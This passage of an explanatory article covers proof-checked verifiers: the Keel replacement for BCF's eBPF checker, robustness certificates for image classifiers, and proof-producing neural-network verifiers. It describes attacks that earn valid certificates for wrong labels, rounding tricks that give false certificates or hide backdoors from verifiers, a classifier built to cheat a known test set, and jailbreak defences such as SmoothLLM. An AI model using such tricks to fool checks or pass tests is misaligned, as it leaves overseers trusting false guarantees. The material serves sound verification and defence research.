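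Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte found 13 bugs in BCF's checker while describing it formally. In the most striking one, the checker read the inputs of certain steps but accepted the certificate's conclusion without checking it. These steps make up 7.2% of all steps in the certificates for 361 of BCF's test files, and at least one occurs in the 33-step proof above. Six other bugs were unsound rules, four were missing checks, and two were memory errors.

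One of the unsound rules concerned comparisons between products. For ordinary whole numbers, multiplying two numbers by the same positive number never changes which is larger. Computer arithmetic has a fixed number of bits, and a product that needs more bits wraps around. With signed 8-bit numbers, which end at 127, 64 times 2 comes out as −128, so doubling both 0 and 64 reverses their order. The rule needed a condition that the products fit in the available bits, which BCF's version lacked. The Keel team found this when they tried and failed to prove the rule sound.

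The Keel team then built forged certificates, including one that BCF's checker accepts for any formula, and confirmed that a kernel with the checker accepts forgeries. The practical danger was limited because Sun had posted BCF as a request for comments and enabled it only for privileged users. The team had to add BCF to Linux 6.19 themselves to test it.

Sun had also tested the checker on proofs from cvc5 and with tools that look for memory errors, which found none. But cvc5 is designed to produce valid proofs, and a checker that skips a step still gives the right answer if that step is correct. Tests with such proofs therefore reveal little about how the checker handles a deliberately invalid one. The programs in BCF's evaluation were fine, since the kernel accepted exactly the same files when the Keel team repeated the loading tests with their own checker. A certificate that a broken checker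 accepts may still be valid, but the checker's acceptance is poor evidence of that.

### A checker with its own proof

Keel is a replacement for BCF's checker that reads the same certificates. Its developers proved it correct in three stages using Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Their plan resembles the one behind verified checkers for mathematics.

They first wrote the checker as a purely mathematical function, with no concern for memory or speed, and proved that it is sound: if it accepts a certificate for φ, no values make φ true. The proof uses an invariant, "every conclusion so far follows from φ":

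1. It holds at the start, because there are no conclusions yet.
2. Every step preserves it, because each of the 50 rules yields only what follows from φ and the earlier conclusions.
3. A certificate has to end with the conclusion "false". If "false" follows from φ, then φ can never be true.

Nearly all the work is in the second line. One of the 50 rules looks up algebraic identities in a table of 164 entries, and each entry needs its own proof. The failed proof for the product rule was one of these proofs. The team added 13 identities to test how hard the table is to extend. The additions took a median of 35 lines of Lean each, and none required changing the checker's C functions.

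The kernel can't run Lean programs, so in the second stage the team wrote the checker in C and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the mathematical function does. They defined a small part of C inside Lean, called EmbC. An EmbC program gets stuck if it does anything that C leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array, much as Necula and Lee's imaginary processor got stuck at a forbidden memory access. The proof also shows that the checker never gets stuck and frees all the memory it takes. It covers every response the kernel is allowed to give, so it holds even if a request for memory fails. In that case the checker may reject a valid certificate, which is inconvenient but safe.

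A sound checker could still do harm if a malicious certificate made it run for hours or use up the kernel's memory. A short certificate can describe an enormous expression by reusing the same parts. Keel therefore starts with time and memory budgets that grow linearly with the length of the input. Before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, it subtracts the amount needed from the budget, and it rejects the certificate if too little is left. The third stage was to prove that this accounting covers every operation, so time and memory use grow at most linearly with the length of the input. The proof doesn't need to show that the checker's data structures are efficient, since an inefficient one would exhaust the budget. No certificate exhausted the budget in the tests.

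Keel's C code has about 6,600 lines, more than the checker it replaces. It is not small enough for people to read, as de Bruijn wanted a checker to be, so its users rely on its proofs instead of reading the code. The part of the proofs that connects the C code to the mathematical function has 52,398 lines.

The team compared the two checkers on 1,891 certificates from BCF's collection. Keel accepted the 1,522 that BCF's checker accepts and 16 more valid ones. It also processed 64 million randomly altered certificates without crashing, hanging or leaking memory. The proofs already rule out such failures in the EmbC program, so the random tests are most useful as evidence about the steps between that program and the compiled code.

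The proofs did not make the checker slower. Both checkers take about 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of the certificates. On the rest, which are larger, BCF's checker takes a median of 110 microseconds and Keel takes 55. Keel is faster largely because it stores each expression only once and can compare two expressions by comparing their positions in memory. Keel uses more memory, 13 KB against 10 KB for the median certificate.

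### What Keel leaves in the trusted base

The Keel team list six things that must still be right:

- the analyser, including the code that builds φ;
- their definition of arithmetic on fixed-width numbers;
- their definition of EmbC;
- their description of how the kernel responds to requests, for instance for memory;
- the 268-line program that prints EmbC as ordinary C;
- the C compiler.

Lean belongs on the list as well, because the team rely on it to check every proof.

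The analyser is the weakest of the components that Keel's users have to trust. BCF changes about 1,400 lines of it, mainly to record calculations and build φ. Users have to trust this new code, just as the host in 1996 had to trust its formula generator. Appel's foundational version later removed the need to trust that generator. The analyser also still decides every check that it doesn't hand over to the solver. Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025) found 13 bugs in the analyser, some of which could let an attacker gain extra privileges or read confidential data.

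Nobody has proved the whole analyser sound. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) calls such a proof an open research problem and a huge undertaking, partly because the code changes so much with every release. Some parts are checked regularly, though. The kernel's automated testing now includes Agni, a tool that derives formulas from the analyser's source code and uses them to test whether the analyser's range calculations are sound. Rutgers' *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni* describes the tool.

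Fink and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich want to move the entire search for a safety argument out of the kernel. In their design, the certificate contains the invariants for the whole program, including its loops, and the kernel only checks them. Their prototype handles a subset of eBPF programs. They would still need an explicit safety policy for everything an eBPF program can do, including the many kernel functions it can call. They regard writing and maintaining that policy as a central problem.

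### Proofs written by AI

The Keel team developed the Lean proofs with two AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers chose the design and the theorems to prove. Under their direction, the tools helped write the mathematical checker, its C version and the proofs about both, and compared BCF's code with the formal description. The team confirmed each of the 13 bugs separately, with a failed proof, a certificate, a random test or a reading of the code.

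Lean checks every step of the tools' proofs, so the proofs do not have to be trusted. An AI model that writes a proof is untrusted, as cvc5 is, and a mistake in its proof wastes time but does not make Lean accept a false theorem. The theorems about the checker depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

But the tools also helped write EmbC and the program that prints it as C, and both are in the trusted base. The team also proved in Lean that EmbC agrees with Clight, an established formal definition of a large part of C. The printer has no such proof, so people have to read its 268 lines or rely on tests of the C it prints.

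## Robustness certificates for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat". Nobody can write a full specification for one, because there is no formal definition of a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore certify *robustness*, a narrower property they can define exactly. A classifier is robust if small changes to the picture do not change the label.

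Ordinary neural networks lack this property. If a network labels a picture correctly, an attacker can usually make it return a different label by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. Researchers have proposed many defences, and stronger attacks have broken most of them. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 on which a standard attack failed after 200 steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search then found a change of the permitted size that made the network classify the 8 as a 2.

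A *robustness certificate* guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every image within a certain distance, the *certified radius*, of a particular input. Distance is usually Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each. Some methods instead measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value.

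### Right labels and certified labels

The certificate does not guarantee that the label is right. A label can be right or wrong, and certified or not, in any combination:

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| **Right label** | The label is right, and no change within the radius alters it. | The label is right, but a small change might alter it. |
| **Wrong label** | The label is wrong, and every picture within the radius gets the same wrong label. | The label is wrong, and a small change might alter it. |

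Most methods are incomplete, so a label without a certificate may still be robust. Researchers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that get the right label and a certificate of at least a given radius. Measuring this requires knowing the right labels, but a user with a new image sees only whether there is a certificate.

### Randomized smoothing

The most widely used certificates come from *randomized smoothing*. Earlier researchers had proposed the method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for it. They start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a new classifier g from it. To label a picture x, g considers all the noisy copies of x that one gets by adding a random number to every pixel value, and returns the label that f gives most often:

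g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

The noise ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every picture closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula still gives a valid radius if pA is only a lower bound and pB only an upper bound.

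Suppose that σ = 0.5, pA is at least 0.99 and pB is at most 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and at least 99% of the cloud has label A. If an attacker moves the picture a distance d, the cloud moves with it. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, so that all the B pictures lie straight ahead. In this case the share of the moved cloud with label A is

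Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ).

At d = 1, this probability is Φ(2.326 − 2), or about 63%, so A is still the most likely class. At d = 1.16, it falls to about 50%. Any other classifier with the same pA gives A at least this probability at the same distance, so the guarantee holds without any knowledge of how f works. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed if only pA and pB are known about f.

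For a neural network, nobody can calculate pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound for pA that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), using the bound for pA and 1 − pA for pB. Otherwise, abstain.

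In the example, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must get the same label for the lower bound to be 0.99. At this confidence level, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. Among 10,000 certified images, up to ten false certificates would be unsurprising.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound for pA is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 100 copies, the limit is 1.5σ. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 67% of unaltered test images correctly with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

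Smoothing was the first certified method to work on full-size ImageNet images, because it only has to run the network, however large, rather than analyse it. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to reach a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, which nobody can compute exactly. In practice, a program estimates g's label by classifying perhaps 100 noisy copies of the image and taking a majority vote, and it abstains if the vote is close. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change g's label but may be able to make the vote close enough that the program abstains.

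### What a third party can check

A smoothing certificate consists of a label and a radius, with no evidence that either is correct. Anyone could check the odd cycle in the earlier two-colouring example, but a reader can't tell from a reported radius of 1.16 whether the producer ran the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of the image or made the number up.

Publishing more of the run helps only a little. A producer who publishes the noisy pictures with their labels could leave out the ones with the wrong label. Publishing the *seed*, the starting number from which a program generates its random numbers, lets others repeat the run exactly, but a dishonest producer could try thousands of seeds and publish one that happens to support a slightly inflated radius. The third party therefore has to trust the producer's run or draw new random numbers and run the network again, which takes as much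 computation as producing the certificate.

The third party also needs access to the model, which companies may want to keep secret. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) describes how an auditor can run the smoothing test on a hidden model using secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets parties compute a result jointly without revealing their inputs.

Resampling has its own trusted base, which includes the classifier and the random number generator. The classifier must treat each noisy copy independently of the others. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards would get false certificates. The random numbers must also follow the right distribution. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*,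 altered one bit in every 64 of a common random number generator's output, which made smoothing misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the tests that the US standards agency NIST recommends, and an auditor who resampled with it would confirm the false radius.

### Interval bounds on a small network

Other certificates involve no chance. *Interval bound propagation* starts with a range for each input value and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each later value. If the final ranges allow only one label, that label is certified.

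Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), s = h₁ + h₂ − 1,

and returns "cat" if s is positive and "dog" otherwise. The input is (0.8, 0.3), and each value may change by up to 0.1 or, in a harder test, by up to 0.2.

| Value | For the input itself | With changes up to 0.1 | With changes up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
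| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| s | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.4 |

The method certifies the label "cat" for changes up to 0.1, because s is always positive. It gives no certificate for changes up to 0.2, where the range for s includes negative numbers.

The label is in fact robust at 0.2. When x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, s equals 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.2 here. The method misses this because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₂ = 0.1, with the lowest h₂, which requires x₂ = 0.5. The Linux kernel's analyser made the same kind of mistake when it rejected the safe program with the 800-byte buffer. In this network, the label changes only when x₁ falls by 0.3, but interval bounds can certify only changes smaller than 0.15.

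Anyone who has the network's weights can repeat the calculation and get the same ranges, apart from rounding. Unlike smoothing, the calculation needs no random seed and has no 0.1% chance of error. Gowal and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, compared with 100,000 runs for smoothing. But this check requires the network's weights, while a smoothing check only requires running the model.

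The bounds get looser with every layer, and for a large network trained in the usual way they are too loose to be useful. Gowal and colleagues trained networks so that the bounds stayed tight. In 2018, they reached a certified accuracy of 32% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, when every pixel value could change by up to 8 brightness levels. They counted the certified images with a slower program that can analyse a fixed network exactly. On shrunken ImageNet pictures, they reached 6% for changes of one level.

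Another deterministic method uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a number K such that moving the input a distance d changes the network's score by at most Kd. If the sign of the score decides the label and the score is s, the label can't change within a radius of |s|/K. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but Voráček and Hein put this product at 10^30 or more for the ordinary deep networks used with smoothing. A K that large makes the certified radius practically zero, so researchers build networks in which each layer has a constant of 1.

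### Valid certificates for wrong labels

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that alters a picture so that it gets a wrong label and a large, valid certified radius. It is therefore a mistake to take a large radius as a sign that nobody has tampered with a picture.

The certificate rules out attacks that make small changes, but an attack can still use changes that are large in Euclidean distance and hard to see. For example, a smooth change in brightness across a whole picture can add up to a large distance and still look natural. One such attack searches for a change that makes the network give noisy copies of the picture the same wrong label, and penalises changes that are rough, alter the overall colour, or affect red, green and blue differently. In one case, a smoothed classifier labelled a picture of a black swan as a hook, with a large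 certified radius.

The table gives the average certified radii for natural images and for the altered ones with wrong labels:

| Noise σ | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, altered | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger radii on average. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the altered images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. To save computing time, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet image, which may have weakened the attack. Many wrong labels on ImageNet still had radii large enough to look credible to a user.

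Attackers can also obtain deterministic certificates for wrong labels. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked small CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval bounds to withstand changes of 8 brightness levels. On average, 33% of the altered images received a certified wrong label, while only 28% of natural images received a certified right label.

Each of these certificates correctly guarantees that pictures within a certain radius of the altered one get the same label. The original picture is outside that radius, so the certificate does not cover it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) found that certificates can help attackers, who can use the certified radius to work out how far they must move a picture before its label can change. An attack that used this information found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks.

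### Certificates broken by rounding

The proofs behind these methods assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result of almost every calculation. This rounding can make a certificate false even though the theorem behind it is correct.

Voráček and Hein built a one-pixel example in which randomized smoothing gives a false certificate. Their classifier takes a number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result is exactly x and 0 otherwise. With real numbers it would always return 1. With floating-point numbers, it returns 1 for practically every x that came from adding noise to 210/255, because such an x has already gone through the same kind of rounding. For noise added to 0, it returns 1 only 46% of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore gives label 1 at 210/255 and label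 0 at 0, which is about 0.82 away. Yet smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples certified that the label doesn't change within a radius of 1.26 around 210/255.

The proof relies on the noise distributions of neighbouring images overlapping, so that a classifier cannot identify which image a noisy copy came from. Rounding leaves traces of the original in each copy, and over thousands of pixel values these traces add up until the distributions hardly overlap. Voráček and Hein used this effect to build a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images sorted into two groups, even though each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could hide such a classifier inside an ordinary one to cheat on a known test set, as car makers did with emissions tests.

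The repair is to round each noisy picture to a fixed grid of brightness levels before the network sees it. Each pixel then has only a limited number of possible values, so a program can calculate their probabilities to any precision and sample them using random whole numbers. This removes both the rounding errors from adding the noise and any errors from the usual generators of normal random numbers. With the repair, the one-pixel example gets a radius of 0.6, which is correct. If all images share the same noise, a CIFAR-10 certificate takes 9.87 seconds with the repair and 9.82 without it.

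For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the repaired and unrepaired methods gave certified accuracies within about one percentage point of each other, so rounding has probably done little harm to published results. But an auditor who suspects deliberate cheating has good reason to insist on the repair.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for rounding failures in ordinary classifiers instead of building special ones. For a linear classifier, the exact radius is the distance to a flat boundary, so any adversarial example within that radius must come from rounding. They calculated where the boundary should be and tried many floating-point numbers right next to it. One handwritten digit had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925 and an adversarial example at a distance of 333.6087764918924. The attack succeeded on up to 23% of the images for a given classifier.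 Rounding had also made some of the measured distances too small, and when Jin and colleagues allowed for this, the highest rate fell to 0.16%.

Jin and colleagues also reported success against smoothing, on up to 21% of images with 100 samples and up to 4.8% with 10,000. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this, and their objections are convincing. The attack compared majority votes, which can be wrong by chance when the labels are nearly tied, and it tried up to 1,000 variants of each image, so some were likely to succeed by luck. The sharp drop in success with more samples also suggests sampling error more than rounding. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to smoothing's built-in chance of failure.

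Jin and colleagues propose calculating the radius with ranges instead of single numbers, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up at each step, and reporting the final lower end. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. They left its use in other methods to future work. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would not be sound, because they could construct linear classifiers with much larger rounding errors.

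### Certified accuracy in 2026

Smoothing remains the method that scales best, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), and researchers still use the 2019 sampling procedure. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, uses it with 99.9% confidence and 10,000 samples. Recent results for Euclidean distance are:

| Images | Method | Radius | Certified accuracy |
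|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | smoothing | 0.75 | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | smoothing | 1.5 | 32.7% |

The smoothing figures come from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), and the Lipschitz figures come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). *LipNeXt* made it practical to train Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. At radius 1 on ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from 14.2% to 22.4%, a large gain for a deterministic method but still well below the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019. At radius 0.14, the largest LipNeXt network was only half a percentage point ahead of a 2025 network with 86 million parameters, though the smaller network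 was also trained on extra computer-generated images.

The networks are often much smaller when the limit is on the change to each pixel value. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still follows recent practice and tests a seven-layer network on small images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz methods as the undisputed leaders for changes of up to 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10.

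The amount of computation smoothing needs is still a problem. Some of the best ImageNet results use a *diffusion model*, a large network that removes the noise before classification. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times as fast but less accurate on ImageNet. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a test that needs little computation and predicts whether a picture would pass the full certification. The test has a limit on how often it wrongly approves a picture, but that limit is an average over many pictures, so it is a weaker guarantee for any particular one.

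### Certificates for language models

No comparable certificate exists for the open-ended answers of language models, partly because text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt, while a complete rewording can preserve it.

Researchers have adapted smoothing to narrower tasks. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certify that a model's prediction will not change when someone replaces words in the prompt with synonyms. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) provides certificates for random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. Random changes are a much weaker threat than an attacker who chooses the worst change, and the method does not yet cover long answers.

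SmoothLLM is a defence against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. It runs the model on several copies of a prompt with randomly altered characters. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always stops working once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) instead assumes that the jailbreak then has only a small probability of working, which is estimated from data. That is more plausible, but a new kind of jailbreak may not behave like the ones in the data. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the attack except its size.

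*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies generated text, including an AI agent's calls to software tools. Its guarantees cover attacks that tamper with the training data, but not malicious prompts given to the finished model.

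## Neural-network verifiers that produce proofs

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a specification and searches for an input on which the network violates the specification. It returns such an input, called a *counterexample*, or reports that none exists, unless it runs out of time. Interval bounds could not certify the small cat-or-dog network at changes of 0.2, although its label was robust. Many verifiers can prove more than interval bounds can by splitting a hard question into easier cases, and some are complete given enough time.

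The oldest test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for helping one aircraft avoid another. Each network takes five measurements, such as distance and speed, and outputs one of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a specification: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never outputs "clear of conflict".

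As with other programs, a counterexample is easy to check, but when the verifier reports that none exists, the user has to trust it. That takes a lot of trust, because a verifier is a large program tuned for speed and usually relies on floating-point arithmetic.

### Wrong answers that are hard to notice

In 2021, two groups showed that this trust could be misplaced. Jia and Rinard developed a way to find counterexamples for networks that a verifier had declared safe. The verifier assumed exact real-number arithmetic, but the network ran in floating point. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

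The order of operations alone can change the result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, and 1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. An attacker can use such a discrepancy to build part of a network so that it has no effect in the verifier's arithmetic but changes the output when the network runs.

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on the same questions. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The organisers usually don't know the right answers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A verifier gains 10 points for a right answer and loses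 150 for a wrong one. When verifiers disagree, one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample, or the answer that no violation exists is treated as correct.

One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, searches for violations near the extremes, and can return "none exists" if it finds none. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but they generally lose points only if somebody finds a counterexample. Another entrant, Agate, came last, partly because a late bug invalidated its counterexamples. The organisers could detect this by running the networks on them, but a bug that produced false "none exists" answers would be much harder to detect.

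Before 2026, the organisers let counterexamples miss the specification's limits by a small amount to allow for rounding. Two contradictory answers could then both count as right, one under the exact specification and one under the looser version. The input must now meet the specification exactly. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that answered "none exists", so contradictory answers can still both score. Two sets of questions also test directly for unsound verifiers. One consists of networks built from logical formulas with known answers, and the other includes counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find.

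The second-place tool, vibecheck, was written with Claude Code in two months. If it produced certificates, users would not need to care how it was written, but none of the 2026 teams mentions proofs for "none exists" answers in describing its tool.

### Adding inequalities up to a contradiction

Most of these networks consist largely of *ReLU units*. A ReLU unit takes a number x and returns y = max(0, x). Suppose that x is at most 1 and that the specification requires y to stay below 1.1. A counterexample would need x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.1. The unit is either active, which means that it passes x on unchanged, or inactive, which means that it returns 0. In each case, some of the inequalities that a counterexample must satisfy add up to something false:

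| | Active: x ≥ 0 and y = x | Inactive: x ≤ 0 and y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the input | x ≤ 1 | not needed |
| What the unit does | y − x ≤ 0 | y ≤ 0 |
| The supposed violation | −y ≤ −1.1 | −y ≤ −1.1 |
| **Sum** | **0 ≤ −0.1** | **0 ≤ −1.1** |

No counterexample exists, and a reader can confirm this by adding up two columns.

In larger examples, some inequalities have to be multiplied by a number before the addition. The list of multipliers is called a *Farkas certificate*. Write the inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables. A certificate is then a list λ with

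λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

No multiplier is negative, and when each inequality is multiplied by its multiplier and the results are added, all the variables cancel and the number left on the right is negative. If some v satisfied the inequalities, then 0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible. By Farkas' lemma, every set of linear inequalities without a solution has such a certificate.

The cat-or-dog network, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and s = h₁ + h₂ − 1, is a good example. With changes of up to 0.2, x₁ is at least 0.6, and a counterexample would need s ≤ 0:

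| Inequality | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0 | the supposed violation | 1 |
| h₁ + h₂ − s ≤ 1 | definition of s | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − h₁ ≤ 0 | max(0, a) is at least a | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ − h₂ ≤ 0 | max(0, a) is at least a | 1 |
| −x₁ ≤ −0.6 | limit on the input | 2 |

The sum is 0 ≤ −0.2. The interval bounds failed because of x₂, which cancels in the sum. This certificate doesn't need separate cases, because the third and fourth inequalities are true whether the units are active or not.

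### Marabou's proof trees

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, made an established verifier, Marabou, produce certificates of this kind. Marabou searches like this:

1. It writes the network's sums and the limits on inputs and outputs as linear constraints, leaving open whether each ReLU unit is active.
2. A linear-programming solver looks for values that satisfy the constraints. If there are none, this branch is finished, and the solver's calculation supplies the multipliers.
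3. If the solver finds values that also agree with every ReLU unit, they give a counterexample.
4. If not, Marabou picks a unit, splits the question into an active and an inactive case, and starts again with each.

When the answer is "none exists", the search produces a tree of cases in which every branch ends in a contradiction. The proof is a copy of this tree with a certificate at each end point, or *leaf*. The checker goes through the tree, confirms that every split covers both cases of a unit in the network, and does the addition at each leaf. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou chose which unit to split.

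Splitting takes a lot of computation, so Marabou avoids it where it can. In the first example, x ≤ 1 implies y ≤ 1 whether or not the unit is active, and this contradicts −y ≤ −1.1, so no split is needed. The proof records such a step as a *lemma*, along with the rule that justifies it. Marabou has eight such rules for ReLU units.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 questions about ACAS Xu. Marabou reported that no counterexample existed for 113 of them, and its proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, probably because of rounding errors in the multipliers. A single bad leaf makes a proof incomplete, so only 97 of the 113 proofs passed. The team then gave the 77 failed cases to cvc5, the solver that also supplies proofs for eBPF programs. It took less than 20 seconds per case to confirm that none contained a counterexample, which meant Marabou's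 answers were right even where its proofs failed.

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually faster than the original search. But Isac and colleagues had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% probably doesn't include the speed lost by switching them off. The proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the question before the search begins. A mistake there could lead to a valid proof about the wrong question, as could a bug in the formula generator of the original proof-carrying code.

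### Large proofs, and why short ones may not exist

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, each either active or inactive, which gives 2^300 combinations. The proofs in the 2022 experiment had about 13,000 leaves on average, because most branches end in a contradiction long before every unit has been fixed as active or inactive. Still, the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks.

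Some of this bulk is unnecessary, because Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, before it can determine which ones the proof will need. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work backward from the contradiction at each leaf to find the lemmas it depends on, directly or indirectly, and delete the rest. They also look for lemmas that a step uses but does not need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but lengthened the search by 7% to 20%. Because it removes lemmas and not leaves, it does not address the exponential growth in the number of cases.

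There may be no general way to avoid that growth. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" means that the certificate's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does this network have a counterexample?" is in NP because the counterexample can serve as the certificate. *coNP* is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate.

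Deciding whether a network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*, so every other question in NP can be translated into it. The competition's networks built from logical formulas are one such translation. Each network has a counterexample exactly if some choice of true and false for the variables makes its formula true. If every safe network had a short proof of safety, then every formula that can never be true would have a short proof of that too, and NP would equal coNP. Isac and colleagues call the question of whether they are equal a major open problem, and most experts expect the two classes to differ.

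This would not rule out short proofs for particular networks. The cat-or-dog network has a five-line proof, and developers can train a network so that its proofs are easier to find. But if NP and coNP differ, any method of this kind will have some safe networks whose shortest proofs are too long to be practical.

### From a C++ checker to Imandra

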